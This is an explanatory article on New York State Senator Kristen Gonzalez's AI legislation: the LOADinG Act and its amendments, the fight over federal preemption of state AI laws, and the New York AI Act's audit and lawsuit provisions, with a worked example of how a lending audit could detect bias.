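# Kristen Gonzalez's technology and AI policy agenda in the New York State Senate

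## Her committee post and her case for regulating AI

Kristen Gonzalez is a Democratic member of the New York State Senate who has written many of the state's bills on artificial intelligence (AI). She was elected in 2022 and took office in January 2023, representing the 59th district, a newly drawn seat covering parts of western Queens, northern Brooklyn and the East Side of Manhattan. She previously worked as a product manager in the technology industry, according to her campaign's biography, *About Kristen*. She belongs to the Democratic Socialists of America, whose candidates in New York usually run as Democrats. Gonzalez chairs the Elections Committee and the Internet and Technology Committee, according to the New York State Senate's *About Kristen Gonzalez*. She does most of her work on AI through the Internet and Technology Committee.

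### What a committee chair can and cannot do

A bill in the State Senate goes first to a standing committee, whose chair sets the agenda and so decides, in practice, which bills get a vote. A chair can also call public hearings and use the position to package colleagues' bills and campaign for them. Gonzalez has done all of this. She held a hearing on high-risk AI in January 2026, three months later than first scheduled, and her committee passed 11 bills the following month, according to the New York State Senate.

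Her authority ends there. The Senate's majority leader controls which bills reach the floor, and the Assembly, the larger of the two houses, has its own committees and leaders. The governor owes a committee chair nothing. A bill's full route looks like this:

1. A senator introduces the bill, usually with a matching Assembly bill under a different number, and the Senate refers it to a committee.
2. The committee votes. Some bills then go to a second committee, such as Finance.
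3. Each house votes on the same text. Passage takes 32 of 63 senators and 76 of 150 Assembly members.
4. The governor signs or vetoes. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but this is rare.

The current two-year legislative term ends with 2026. Any Gonzalez bill that has not passed both houses by then will die and have to start again in January 2027.

An informal step also matters a good deal for her record. When a governor supports a bill but objects to parts of it, the governor's staff and the sponsors often negotiate changes before the signature. The governor then signs the original bill, and early the next year the legislature passes a follow-up bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the agreed changes. The law that agencies or companies must follow may therefore differ from the text that passed both houses in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Gonzalez's LOADinG Act, on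 automated decisions in state government, in December 2024, and the amendment followed in February 2025. In a March 2025 City & State interview, *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda*, Gonzalez described the result as "a chapter version" of her bill.

### The case Gonzalez makes

Most of her bills concern automated decision-making systems, software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person, such as eligibility for a benefit or a job. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of such a system results in unjustified worse treatment of people in a legally protected group. A use is high-risk when the decision seriously affects someone, for example in hiring, housing, credit, health care or education. Other legislators have led New York's separate work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few large developers build.

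Gonzalez made her case in a May 2025 op-ed for City & State, a magazine on New York politics. The New York State Senate also carries it on its website as *The window of opportunity for action on AI is closing* (2025). She began with present harms, writing that companies already use AI to evaluate job applications, decide on insurance coverage for medical procedures and approve mortgages, and that people rarely have meaningful recourse when a tool gets it wrong. She thinks people of color and people with disabilities are most at risk.

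Her favorite example is weaker than she makes it sound. In an early 2025 Q&A with Pluribus News, a state policy news site, Gonzalez said that UnitedHealthcare had used an AI tool with a 90% error rate to help decide on coverage. The editors added a note that the figure is an allegation from a 2023 class action over denied rehabilitation care, and that the insurer says it pays about 90% of claims when they come in. Her general point holds without the number, since a patient who loses coverage to a faulty tool has a real grievance whatever the tool's average error rate, but the example can't show how common such errors are.

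Gonzalez also argues in the op-ed that history offers only limited windows for regulating a new technology and that the window for AI is closing, though she gives no historical examples there. In the Pluribus interview, she said earlier generations of legislators made mistakes by reacting to technology late, and that hers should be "proactive". Asked whether she could regulate without hindering innovation, she said yes, then added that she was more confident of the need to regulate. Her answer did little to address how much regulation might hinder innovation.

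Her complaint about Congress has better support. Federal lawmakers had passed no broad AI law when she wrote the op-ed, and states had filled some of the gap. She counted more than 60 New York bills on automated decisions, though that count measures interest more than results. Nationally, only 9.5% of the 2025 state bills affecting private companies' development and use of AI passed, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count cited in Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26*.

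Her list includes her own 2024 state law on AI-generated fakes in political communications, which the op-ed calls the FAIR Act. The law regulates deepfakes, chiefly by requiring a disclosure, though City & State described it as a ban.

Gonzalez differs from many other legislators with similar bills in her focus on who gains from AI. She told City & State in March 2025 that she wanted good use of AI tools to make a four-day workweek possible, and in the same interview called for more union apprenticeships and more organizing among technology workers. In her op-ed, she promotes grants for under-resourced schools and community groups to teach AI. In November 2025 she told PoliticsNY that the bill she was proudest of that year was a second version of the LOADinG Act, which she described as "a strong pro-labor bill". But at a meeting in her district the same month, she called AI an "existential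 threat" to the local workforce, as Sinanian reported in *AI, Fascism, and…Noise Pollution?* These positions are consistent if AI's effect on workers depends on who controls it, which is roughly the view one would expect from a democratic socialist.

By 2026 she was applying the same idea to physical infrastructure. In a New York State Senate release on data centers, she said that technology "should improve people's lives, not drive up utility bills," and that working people should share in its benefits. In October she testified to the New York City Council about the threat of AI and talked to City & State about touring data centers around the state, in an interview published as *Kristen Gonzalez and the fight to regulate AI* (Lisa, 2026).

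### AI Week and the May 2025 package

Each May, Gonzalez runs an AI Week at the Capitol in Albany, with a few days of briefings, press conferences and lobbying. The timing is useful because the legislature passes a large share of its bills in the last weeks of the session.

In 2025 she used the week to announce a package of bills with other Democrats. The announcement, the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025), is a bit confused about what was in it. It refers to seven bills and then gives eight numbers. The itemized list further down has seven entries because it leaves out Senator Cordell Cleare's housing bill, which Cleare nonetheless describes in the same release. The number of Senator Lea Webb's film bill also changes, from S6751 to S6571 and back. Putting the pieces together gives this:

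| Bill | Sponsor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| S1169 | Gonzalez | The New York AI Act, against algorithmic discrimination in high-risk uses |
| S7263 | Gonzalez | Liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals |
| S7599 | Gonzalez | Automated decisions by government agencies |
| S335 | Gianaris | Antitrust, including class actions |
| S1854 | Hinchey | AI impact assessments by certain businesses |
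| S6471 | Cleare | Landlords' use of automated tools in housing decisions |
| S6751 (also given as S6571) | Webb | No film tax credit for productions that displace employees with AI or autonomous vehicles |
| S6953 | Gounardes | The RAISE Act, on safety at large frontier developers |

The package goes beyond AI regulation. Senator Michael Gianaris's antitrust bill would apply to any industry, and Webb's bill concerns the terms of a subsidy. The package also includes the RAISE Act, so Gonzalez was publicly backing a frontier-safety bill at the same time as her own. Hochul later signed at least two of the eight bills, the RAISE Act and the government automation bill (as S7599C, in December 2025).

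Much of the package's political support came from unions. Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, called AI "a powerful tool, but not a replacement for human judgment or jobs" and thanked Gonzalez for S7599. The Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers, also spoke in favor of the package, as did privacy groups and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

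The emphasis had shifted by the third AI Week, in May 2026. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages Wrap* (2026) lists nine priority bills. Three dealt with data centers, which the 2025 package did not cover, and two with chatbots. The New York AI Act was still on the list. Gonzalez briefed colleagues on it and released a report on her January hearing.

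### The fight over federal preemption

All of this depends on states keeping the power to regulate AI. In May 2025, a House committee approved a budget provision that would have taken most of that power away for ten years. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except those that removed obstacles to AI or streamlined its development. Federal preemption, in which federal law or policy blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules, usually comes with a federal rule to replace the state ones, but this provision included none.

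Gonzalez organized a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, which she posted as *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium* (Gonzalez, 2025). The letter asked House Republican leaders to remove the provision and work with states on a comprehensive federal law modeled on successful state laws. It also objected that the moratorium would stop a state from setting rules for its own agencies' software. That restriction is probably the hardest part of the provision to defend on grounds of interstate business.

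Sources differ on how many legislators signed the letter. Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers ask House GOP not to block AI regulations* (2025) reported 53, Gonzalez's press release *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (2025) gave 55, and the posted letter has 56 different names, with one senator listed twice. Route Fifty noted that no Republican signed, and neither did the leaders of either house. The letter called AI a bipartisan concern in New York only in the sense that the LOADinG Act had passed with votes from both parties.

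Supporters of a single national rule have a serious argument, because a developer typically sells the same model in every state. If each state defines a high-risk use or an audit in its own way, the company has to satisfy every definition or withhold products from some states, and the strictest large state ends up setting policy for people who can't vote there. Small firms can least afford the lawyers this requires. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer warned that a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could hold back American AI as competition with China intensified.

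Gonzalez responded to that article in an open letter with legislators from six other states and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025) argued that American and Chinese companies build similar models with similar methods, so neither side will gain a lasting lead and modest rules won't change that. They added that Congress was choosing between state laws and practically no law, since no federal standard was on offer. They also cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

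Only the second reply is strong. The constitutional argument looks doubtful, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and has barred states from regulating whole fields before, as it did with airline fares and routes in 1978. The letter criticizes Frazier and Thierer for not estimating costs, but it gives no estimate either. It says compliance would be trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which offers little reassurance to a startup.

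The two sides agree more than the letters suggest. Gonzalez told Pluribus News that a patchwork of state laws "also isn't sustainable", and she works with legislators from other states to keep their bills similar. She also asked for a federal law in her letter to Johnson. The two sides mostly disagree about whether Congress may override state rules before writing its own, and whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum standard for states.

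The Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That November Gonzalez told Pluribus News that states "really have a mandate now" to use the power they had protected. The Trump administration then tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces:

- In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
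- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act.

None of these is a statute, and as of late November 2026 neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that also supported Gonzalez's 2025 package, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law alone. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a narrower law built around notice to consumers, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending.

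Congress remains either the main threat to state AI laws or the main solution, depending on the bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers, the companies that build the systems, for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state procurement, protections for minors, or rules for deployers, the organizations that use AI on or with people.

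Much of Gonzalez's agenda would probably survive that text, because it deals with government agencies, employers and children. The RAISE Act looks more exposed, as do the New York AI Act's audits where they apply to developers. In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which improves the odds of a floor. Such a floor would be close to what Gonzalez asked Johnson for in 2025.

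## Automated decisions in state agencies and protections for workers

Most of the AI law that Gonzalez has written concerns how New York's own government uses the technology. The legislature passed two bills on the subject and revised each through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill negotiated with the governor, so the rules changed four times in 14 months. The legislature twice enacted a duty to test automated decision-making systems before using them, but repealed it both times before it took effect. The job protections for public employees lasted, and they now cover nearly every public employer in the state.

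### The LOADinG Act as Hochul signed it

Gonzalez introduced the LOADinG Act (S7543B) in June 2023. Both houses passed it on June 6, 2024, and Hochul signed it on December 21, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543* (2023). The bill had no employment provisions for its first year. Gonzalez added them three days before the final votes, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

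The final text, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), began by requiring human review. A state agency could not use or buy an automated system to help deliver a public benefit, or for anything else that materially affected a person's rights, safety or welfare, unless a trained person oversaw it. That person had to understand the system's limits and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. The definition of a public benefit left out federal programs that the state administers, such as food stamps, but the rule on material effects would probably have covered them.

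The agency also had to complete an impact assessment, a written study of the system's purpose, accuracy, bias and risks, and repeat it every two years and before any major change. The governor and legislative leaders would get each assessment at least 30 days before the agency started using the system, and the public could read it on the agency's website, with some redactions. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced.

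Finally, a system could not cause state employees to lose their jobs, or reduce their regular hours, wages or benefits. Agencies could not transfer employees' existing duties to it, or future duties that employees would ordinarily perform. The ban on transferring future duties was broad, since it reserved for people work that nobody was doing yet.

### What the February 2025 amendment removed

Agencies never had to follow most of these requirements. The main duties were due to start in December 2025, but on February 14, 2025, Hochul signed a chapter amendment (S822/A433) that removed the requirements for human review and impact assessments, the legal newsletter Byte Back reported. The amendment also removed the duty to stop using a biased system.

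The amendment, published by the New York State Assembly, put two kinds of disclosure in their place:

- Each state agency must publish a yearly list of its automated employment tools, meaning software that materially automates or replaces decisions on matters such as hiring, pay, discipline and firing.
- The state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) must publish a yearly inventory of agencies' AI systems that may "directly impact the public", for example by influencing who gets benefits. ITS can withhold details for security and some other reasons.

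The inventory was new because the original act had not created a combined public list. That act had required agencies to publish assessments and to tell the legislature once about the systems they already had.

The amendment moved the job protections into the Civil Service Law, dropped the ban on transferring future duties, and set the protections to expire on July 1, 2028. It also made them cover less software. The original act expressly covered software that applied predefined rules, but the amended protections apply only to AI systems as the inventory defines them, and that definition excludes "basic automation" and simple if-then programs. The law would therefore probably allow a program that rejects every applicant above a fixed income limit to take over a clerk's work.

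### The 2025 government automation law and its partial repeal

Gonzalez tried again with S7599C, which both houses passed in June 2025 and Hochul signed on December 19, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). The bill's text (New York State Senate, 2025) brought back impact assessments and applied them beyond state agencies to counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public universities, public authorities, and police and fire districts.

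The law covered any software that used algorithms, computational models or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making". It exempted basic tools such as calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and email, and internal software for tasks like ordering supplies, provided they did not materially affect anyone's rights or welfare. It also excluded employment tools, which the February amendment already covered.

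An assessment had to include:

- the tool's objectives and how well it could achieve them;
- a summary of its algorithms, design and training data;
- tests for accuracy, fairness and discrimination, covering race, sex, disability, lawful source of income and other characteristics;
- cybersecurity, privacy and public safety risks, and foreseeable misuse;
- the personal data it needed, and any procedure for notifying the people it affected.

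As under the 2024 act, agencies had to send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders 30 days before using the tool, publish it online and do a new one every two years, and they had to stop using a tool if they found bias. Each agency also had to post a list of its tools every December 30.

S7599C brought back human review in a weaker form. The 2024 act had prohibited important uses of automated tools without human review, but S7599C mentions it only when describing which tools need an assessment. That description refers to tools "permitted" under a section that deals with disclosure, so the drafters seem to have copied the older wording without the prohibition it depended on.

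The impact assessments and general tool lists were due to begin on December 19, 2026, but the legislature first repealed them, along with a second state inventory, in the second chapter amendment, S8831 (New York State Senate, 2026). Gonzalez herself introduced the amendment in January 2026. The Senate passed it on January 21 and Hochul signed it on February 13, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). Local governments, school districts and public universities now have to list only their employment tools, and only "to the extent feasible", with the first lists due on December 30, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) accurately described S7599, as signed, as a disclosure law for bodies from police to school districts, but the amendment removed most of that text less than two months after Hochul signed it.

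S7599C had extended the job protections to schools and public universities, and S8831 added counties, cities, towns and villages. S8831 also fixed a drafting error in S7599C's provisions on school districts, which had prohibited the transfer of duties performed by "employees of the state" and so would have protected the wrong people. In *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Civil Service Employees Association, a large public employee union, counts the result as a victory. The protections still expire on July 1, 2028, so the unions will have to secure their renewal.

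### One benefits tool under each version

Suppose a state agency wants to use machine-learning software to screen applications for a state housing benefit and recommend approval or denial. Caseworkers do this screening now.

| Question | LOADinG Act, December 2024 | After the February 2025 amendment | 2025 law, December 2025 | Current law, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a trained person review decisions? | Yes | No | Implied, without a clear prohibition | No |
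| Must the agency test for errors and bias? | Yes, before use and every two years | No | Yes, before use and every two years | No |
| What if it finds bias? | It must stop | No rule | It must stop | No rule |
| What does the public see? | The assessment | An inventory entry | The assessment, a tool list and inventory entries | An inventory entry |
| Can the software replace caseworkers? | No, and it can't take future work | No, and it can't take existing duties | No, and it can't take existing duties | No, and it can't take existing duties |

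The current laws don't require an agency to keep a person in charge of decisions, but if caseworkers make the decisions today, the agency can't hand that work to software. Protecting their jobs therefore also preserves some human involvement. This is a poor substitute for the original rule, because nobody has to make sure that the caseworker understands the software or has time to disagree with its output. If the state created a new benefit with no existing caseworkers, the agency could probably automate the screening from the start.

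The law is harder to apply to software that ranks applications but leaves the decisions to caseworkers, because it doesn't define "displacement" or specify when help with a task becomes a transfer of duties. The Manhattan Institute has searched for court and labor board decisions and found no formal dispute under the law, though such cases often stay private for a year or more.

### What agencies have published

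ITS posted the first inventory, the State of New York's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), on December 30, 2025. It lists each system's agency, vendor, product, main capability and purpose. A benefits applicant could use it to learn that a tool exists, but not how often the tool makes mistakes.

Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any programs, 19 in total, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The programs ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out the facial recognition software it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police do not appear on the list, although they use Dataminr, an AI threat monitor that another agency reported. At a budget hearing in February 2026, ITS director Dru Rai guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". Agencies can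 ask to keep tools off it for privacy or safety reasons, and ITS has not said how many did.

In an April 2025 audit, the state comptroller found that the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) had no inventory of agencies' AI systems and that the state's AI policy had only two sentences on managing bias, Government Technology reported.

Gonzalez, speaking to New York Focus, blamed Hochul for weakening the original transparency rules. She has a point about the lost assessments, which would have provided far more information than an inventory entry. But vague definitions and poor training also explain some of the gaps, and her original law would have faced the same problems, because an agency that doesn't recognize its software as AI won't assess it.

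Agencies do some testing under the state's AI policy, which requires them to complete risk assessments. The Labor Department completed one for Eightfold, a platform it uses to match job seekers with openings. The platform's maker faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. When Gonzalez asked Rai at the February hearing how ITS was managing such risks, he replied, "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk." In June 2026, ITS dropped a rule that had required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to do these assessments jointly with it. The next inventory is due on December 30, 2026.

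### Jobs, services and the duty to test

Unions support these laws by citing errors in automated systems and the threat to jobs. Lyons (2025), the legislative director of the Public Employees Federation, urged Hochul to sign S7599 on behalf of 54,000 state workers. He wrote that existing AI applications had already made significant errors, that the public should know which programs agencies use, and that the bill would prevent displacement. Gonzalez and Mario Cilento of the state AFL-CIO had made a similar case for the original act in an October 2024 op-ed, *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*. They pointed to 25 states that rely on Deloitte systems to run Medicaid or other benefits, where errors had led to wrongful denials and expensive repairs that took years. They also cited COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend and that ProPublica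 found to be racially biased. Because judges still made the decisions in those cases, the COMPAS example supports testing more than it supports human review.

The teachers' union NYSUT and the Professional Staff Congress, which represents City University faculty and staff, worked on the wording of the 2025 extension. The Professional Staff Congress said its purpose was to protect jobs at the university as public employers adopt AI.

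That is also the critics' main complaint. The Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, called the original act "an early Christmas present for the state's public employee unions" and argued that it would make services slower and more expensive. By its reasoning, a similar rule in earlier decades would have led the state to keep its stenographers. The number of state employees in clerical roles fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to 14,700 in 2023 as technology improved, and automated tolling replaced about 2,000 toll collectors while cutting travel times and pollution.

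The history weakens the case for the act less than it seems to, because the act exempted basic office software of the kind that made most typists unnecessary. But the critics are right that the central provision stops an agency from moving existing work to an AI system even if every employee keeps the same job and pay. On a literal reading, the agency can't do so when someone retires either. A benefits office with a long backlog might want to move work this way, and applicants would wait longer because it couldn't.

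It is uncertain how much New York's law limits productivity gains from AI. The Manhattan Institute cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14%, and a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In both cases the AI helped people who kept their jobs, and the law probably allows most such tools. The institute accepts that a drafting assistant may fall outside the law's definition, but expects cautious agency lawyers to treat it as covered anyway. That seems plausible, though there is little direct evidence of it yet.

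Hochul has left little public record of why she sought changes. In her 2024 approval message, which the Empire Center quotes, she wrote that the state must use technology "thoughtfully and responsibly" and that workers should help shape how it develops. The Empire Center described the changes she wanted as technical, which doesn't fit well with the removal of two of the act's three main parts. According to the Manhattan Institute, Gonzalez gave a fuller reason in her memo for the February 2025 amendment, writing that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome. In her memo for the 2026 amendment, she called it "a negotiated change". Hochul also had her own interest in the changes, because she runs most of the agencies that the original act would have bound.

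The complaint about burden has some merit. S7599C would have made every village and fire district assess any software that supported a decision affecting residents, and send the assessment to the governor a month before using the software. Its rule on bias was also crude. It required agencies to describe how they would reduce differences in performance between groups, but also to stop using a tool that produced biased outcomes, and it set no threshold for how large a difference counted as bias. Agencies would have done or commissioned the testing themselves, so they would have had a reason not to test thoroughly.

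The main question is whether disclosure is enough, or whether the law must make an agency test a tool and stop using it if it fails. Disclosure takes little work, and in principle it lets journalists, legislators and lawyers find the tools that deserve attention. People can still sue an agency that discriminates, but they need evidence, and an inventory entry provides almost none. The case for disclosure alone looks weak because the first inventory missed well-known systems and nobody outside the agencies can check the rest. A law narrower than either of Gonzalez's bills would answer most of the objections about burden if it required testing only for high-risk uses, such as benefits and policing, and defined what counts as failure.

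### Private employers

Private companies face no restrictions comparable to the public-sector job protections. A private insurer, for example, can replace its claims staff with software, subject to its contracts and general employment law. The AI Labor Information Act (S8706/A9581), sponsored by Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, would still allow such replacements but would require employers to report them.

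The bill covers publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees that do business in New York. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would tell the state Labor Department each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. They would also describe why they use AI and how people oversee it. The department would publish combined results by industry, region and business size. The AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters support the bill.

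The disclosure bill's data may be hard to interpret because employers would have to estimate changes "due in full or in part" to AI, according to *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Coburn. Two similar companies could count similar layoffs differently. An expert quoted in the National Law Review suggested that the state work with AI labs to get more timely information instead of relying mainly on employers' reports. Even rough annual figures would be useful, though, because legislators are already proposing stronger measures without them. Hinchey and Gonzalez have also sponsored the New York Workforce Stabilization Act, which would require impact assessments from private businesses and add a 2% surcharge on the income of corporations that displace more than a set number of employees through AI, according to the Manhattan Institute.

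Both houses passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), the latest dated report on the bill's progress, reported that it was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision on September 4.

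## Discrimination, personal data and the New York AI Act

Gonzalez's main bill regulating private companies is the New York AI Act, which would require them to prevent, test for and report algorithmic discrimination in high-risk uses of AI. The Senate passed versions of it in June 2025 and June 2026, but the Assembly has passed neither. The 2025 version, S1169A, would have let people sue companies that broke its rules, a right that the 2026 version, S1169B, drops.

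### What S1169A would have required

S1169A had the same text as the New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), sponsored by Michaelle Solages. The bill covered decisions that significantly affected a person's access to employment, education, housing, health care, insurance, financial services or legal services, along with decisions in policing, adoption and child protection.

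An AI system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in one of these decisions. Substantial factors included any factor "capable of altering the outcome", so software that scores job applications would have counted even if a recruiter made every decision. A separate test covered any system with a material impact on someone's rights, safety or welfare, whatever the field.

Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, run a risk management program and hire independent auditors. A developer needed an audit within six months of first offering a system and every year after that. A deployer needed one within six months of starting to use the system, another a year later, and then one every two years. The deployer's audit also had to check the system's accuracy in actual use.

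Developers and deployers would both have to file reports with the attorney general, who would publish them with the audits in an online database. Developers would describe their system's training data and intended uses, and deployers would supply an impact assessment. A developer could avoid nearly all of these duties if its customers agreed in writing to avoid high-risk uses of the system and the developer took reasonable steps to enforce the agreement.

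The people affected would have had three main rights:

- Five business days before using the system for a decision, the deployer had to tell them about it.
- They could opt out and have a human decide instead, within 45 days.
- If they didn't opt out, they could appeal the decision to a human, who normally had 45 days to respond.

None of the notices had to explain the decision itself. Gonzalez's *Hearing Report* (2026) includes a case described by Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College. A patient in serious pain lost her opioid prescription, and then her doctor, because a database called NarxCare had counted her dog's medications as hers and flagged her as a likely addict. Under S1169A, she would have learned that software was involved and could have asked for a human review. But nobody would have had to show her the data, so she might still not have discovered the error.

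### What an audit could find

Friedler also told the hearing that a system with 98% accuracy, applied to everyone in New York State, would get about 400,000 people wrong. The total doesn't show who those people are. Suppose a lender uses AI to decide 100,000 loan applications, again with 98% accuracy, and half the applicants in each of two groups deserve a loan. The numbers here are invented:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
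|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Qualified but rejected | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Unqualified but approved | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| All errors | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 0.75% | 12% | 3% |

The lender can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, yet a qualified applicant in group B is 16 times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. Appeals would help some of the 1,200, but each appeal concerns one person, and the disparity is visible only when someone compares the groups.

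A weak audit could miss it too. The system approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 90%. Under a common rule of thumb in employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, so an auditor who compared only approval rates might see no problem. A better audit would have trained people reassess a sample of rejected applications from each group. With 500 from each, they would expect to find about 4 mistakes in group A and 55 in group B.

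The auditor could then look for the cause. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference told the hearing about a workforce program for low-income communities whose software detected that some applicants arrived late to work. Nobody had programmed the software to consider race or class, but it began favoring people who lived near the office, which screened out applicants from much of Queens and the Bronx.

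S1169A didn't specify which comparisons an auditor had to make or how large a gap was too large. It allowed but didn't require the attorney general to write rules on these points.

### Whether individuals should be able to sue

Under S1169A, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The bill also included a private right of action, which would let harmed individuals sue. In her early 2025 interview with Pluribus News, Gonzalez said this would "shift power away from companies", and that anyone wrongfully discriminated against or significantly harmed by an AI tool should be able to sue the company. Pluribus noted that other states' AI bills had left out such a right because the technology industry fights it harder than almost anything else. Asked whether it was nonnegotiable, Gonzalez said she would fight to keep it.

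Business groups objected most to how the lawsuits would work. If a company asked a court to dismiss a case, the court would have to presume that the company's AI system had broken the law and caused the harm. The company could rebut this only with "clear and convincing evidence", and an audit alone wouldn't be enough. In *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, Pena (2026) spoke for the Partnership for New York City, a group of more than 300 large employers and investors. He argued that companies would have to meet this high standard before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and that many would settle before anyone knew what the law required. A company that uses AI to sort customer complaints or flag fraud might not know in advance whether its tool was high-risk or what "reasonable care" involved.

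The burden would be heaviest for small firms. *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*, the Business Council of New York State's memo against the bill, describes two sisters who own a Dairy Queen on Long Island and were sued for $6 million for paying workers every two weeks instead of weekly. They settled for $450,000. Lawyers and fees took $305,000 of that, and the former workers got less than $200 each.

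The council's description of the bill's standard as "guilty until proven innocent" is exaggerated. The presumption applied only at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when courts already assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true. The plaintiff would still have had to prove the case at trial. The Dairy Queen comparison is also imperfect, because that lawsuit relied on a law under which workers could claim large sums even though they had received all their pay, while S1169A offered compensation for actual harm, plus legal fees.

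But Pena was right about the pressure to settle. The presumption would have let almost any complaint get past the first stage, after which a lawsuit becomes expensive for a small company even if it did nothing wrong. The law has reason to help plaintiffs, because they usually can't see how a system reached its decision. A narrower rule could have helped them by shifting the burden of proof only when a company had skipped its audit or refused to hand over its data.

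### The January 2026 hearing

S1169A died in the Assembly on January 7, 2026, and returned to the Senate. Eight days later Gonzalez held the hearing that her committee had postponed from October 2025. Its official subject was the risks of AI in consequential decisions and the best ways to deal with them, but most of the discussion was about her bill. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Holds Legislative Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 20 witnesses, all there by invitation:

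| Camp | Organizations | View of S1169A |
|---|---|---|
| Unions (2) | Communications Workers of America (CWA) District 1, DC 37 | Support |
| Trade and professional groups (4) | Tech:NYC, TechNet, Business Software Alliance, Society for Human Resource Management | Opposed as drafted |
| Users of AI (3) | Partnership for New York City, Greater New York Hospital Association, Zillow | Two critical; Zillow took no position |
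| Academics and evaluators (4) | Haverford College, New York University, Humane Intelligence, Schellman | Support |
| National advocacy groups (3) | Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Federation of America | Support |
| Civil rights and community groups (4) | NAACP, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, New Economy Project, Just Futures | Support |

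The unions talked mostly about surveillance and jobs. Mia McDonald of CWA said that call centers use AI to analyze workers' tone of voice, and that employers track broadband technicians by GPS and may discipline them for stopping to use a bathroom. Odetty Tineo of DC 37, which represents city workers, wanted employers to bargain with unions before using AI in high-risk employment decisions. S1169A covered decisions about pay, promotion and firing, but it did not require bargaining or set a general limit on surveillance.

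Industry witnesses argued that discrimination is already illegal, whether or not a company uses software. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC proposed that the attorney general review existing law for gaps and send out testers, as fair housing groups do with landlords. Senator Michelle Hinchey thought industry was contradicting itself by calling existing law adequate while asking for a national AI law. The two positions are largely compatible, since someone can think new rules are unnecessary and still prefer one national law to separate laws in fifty states.

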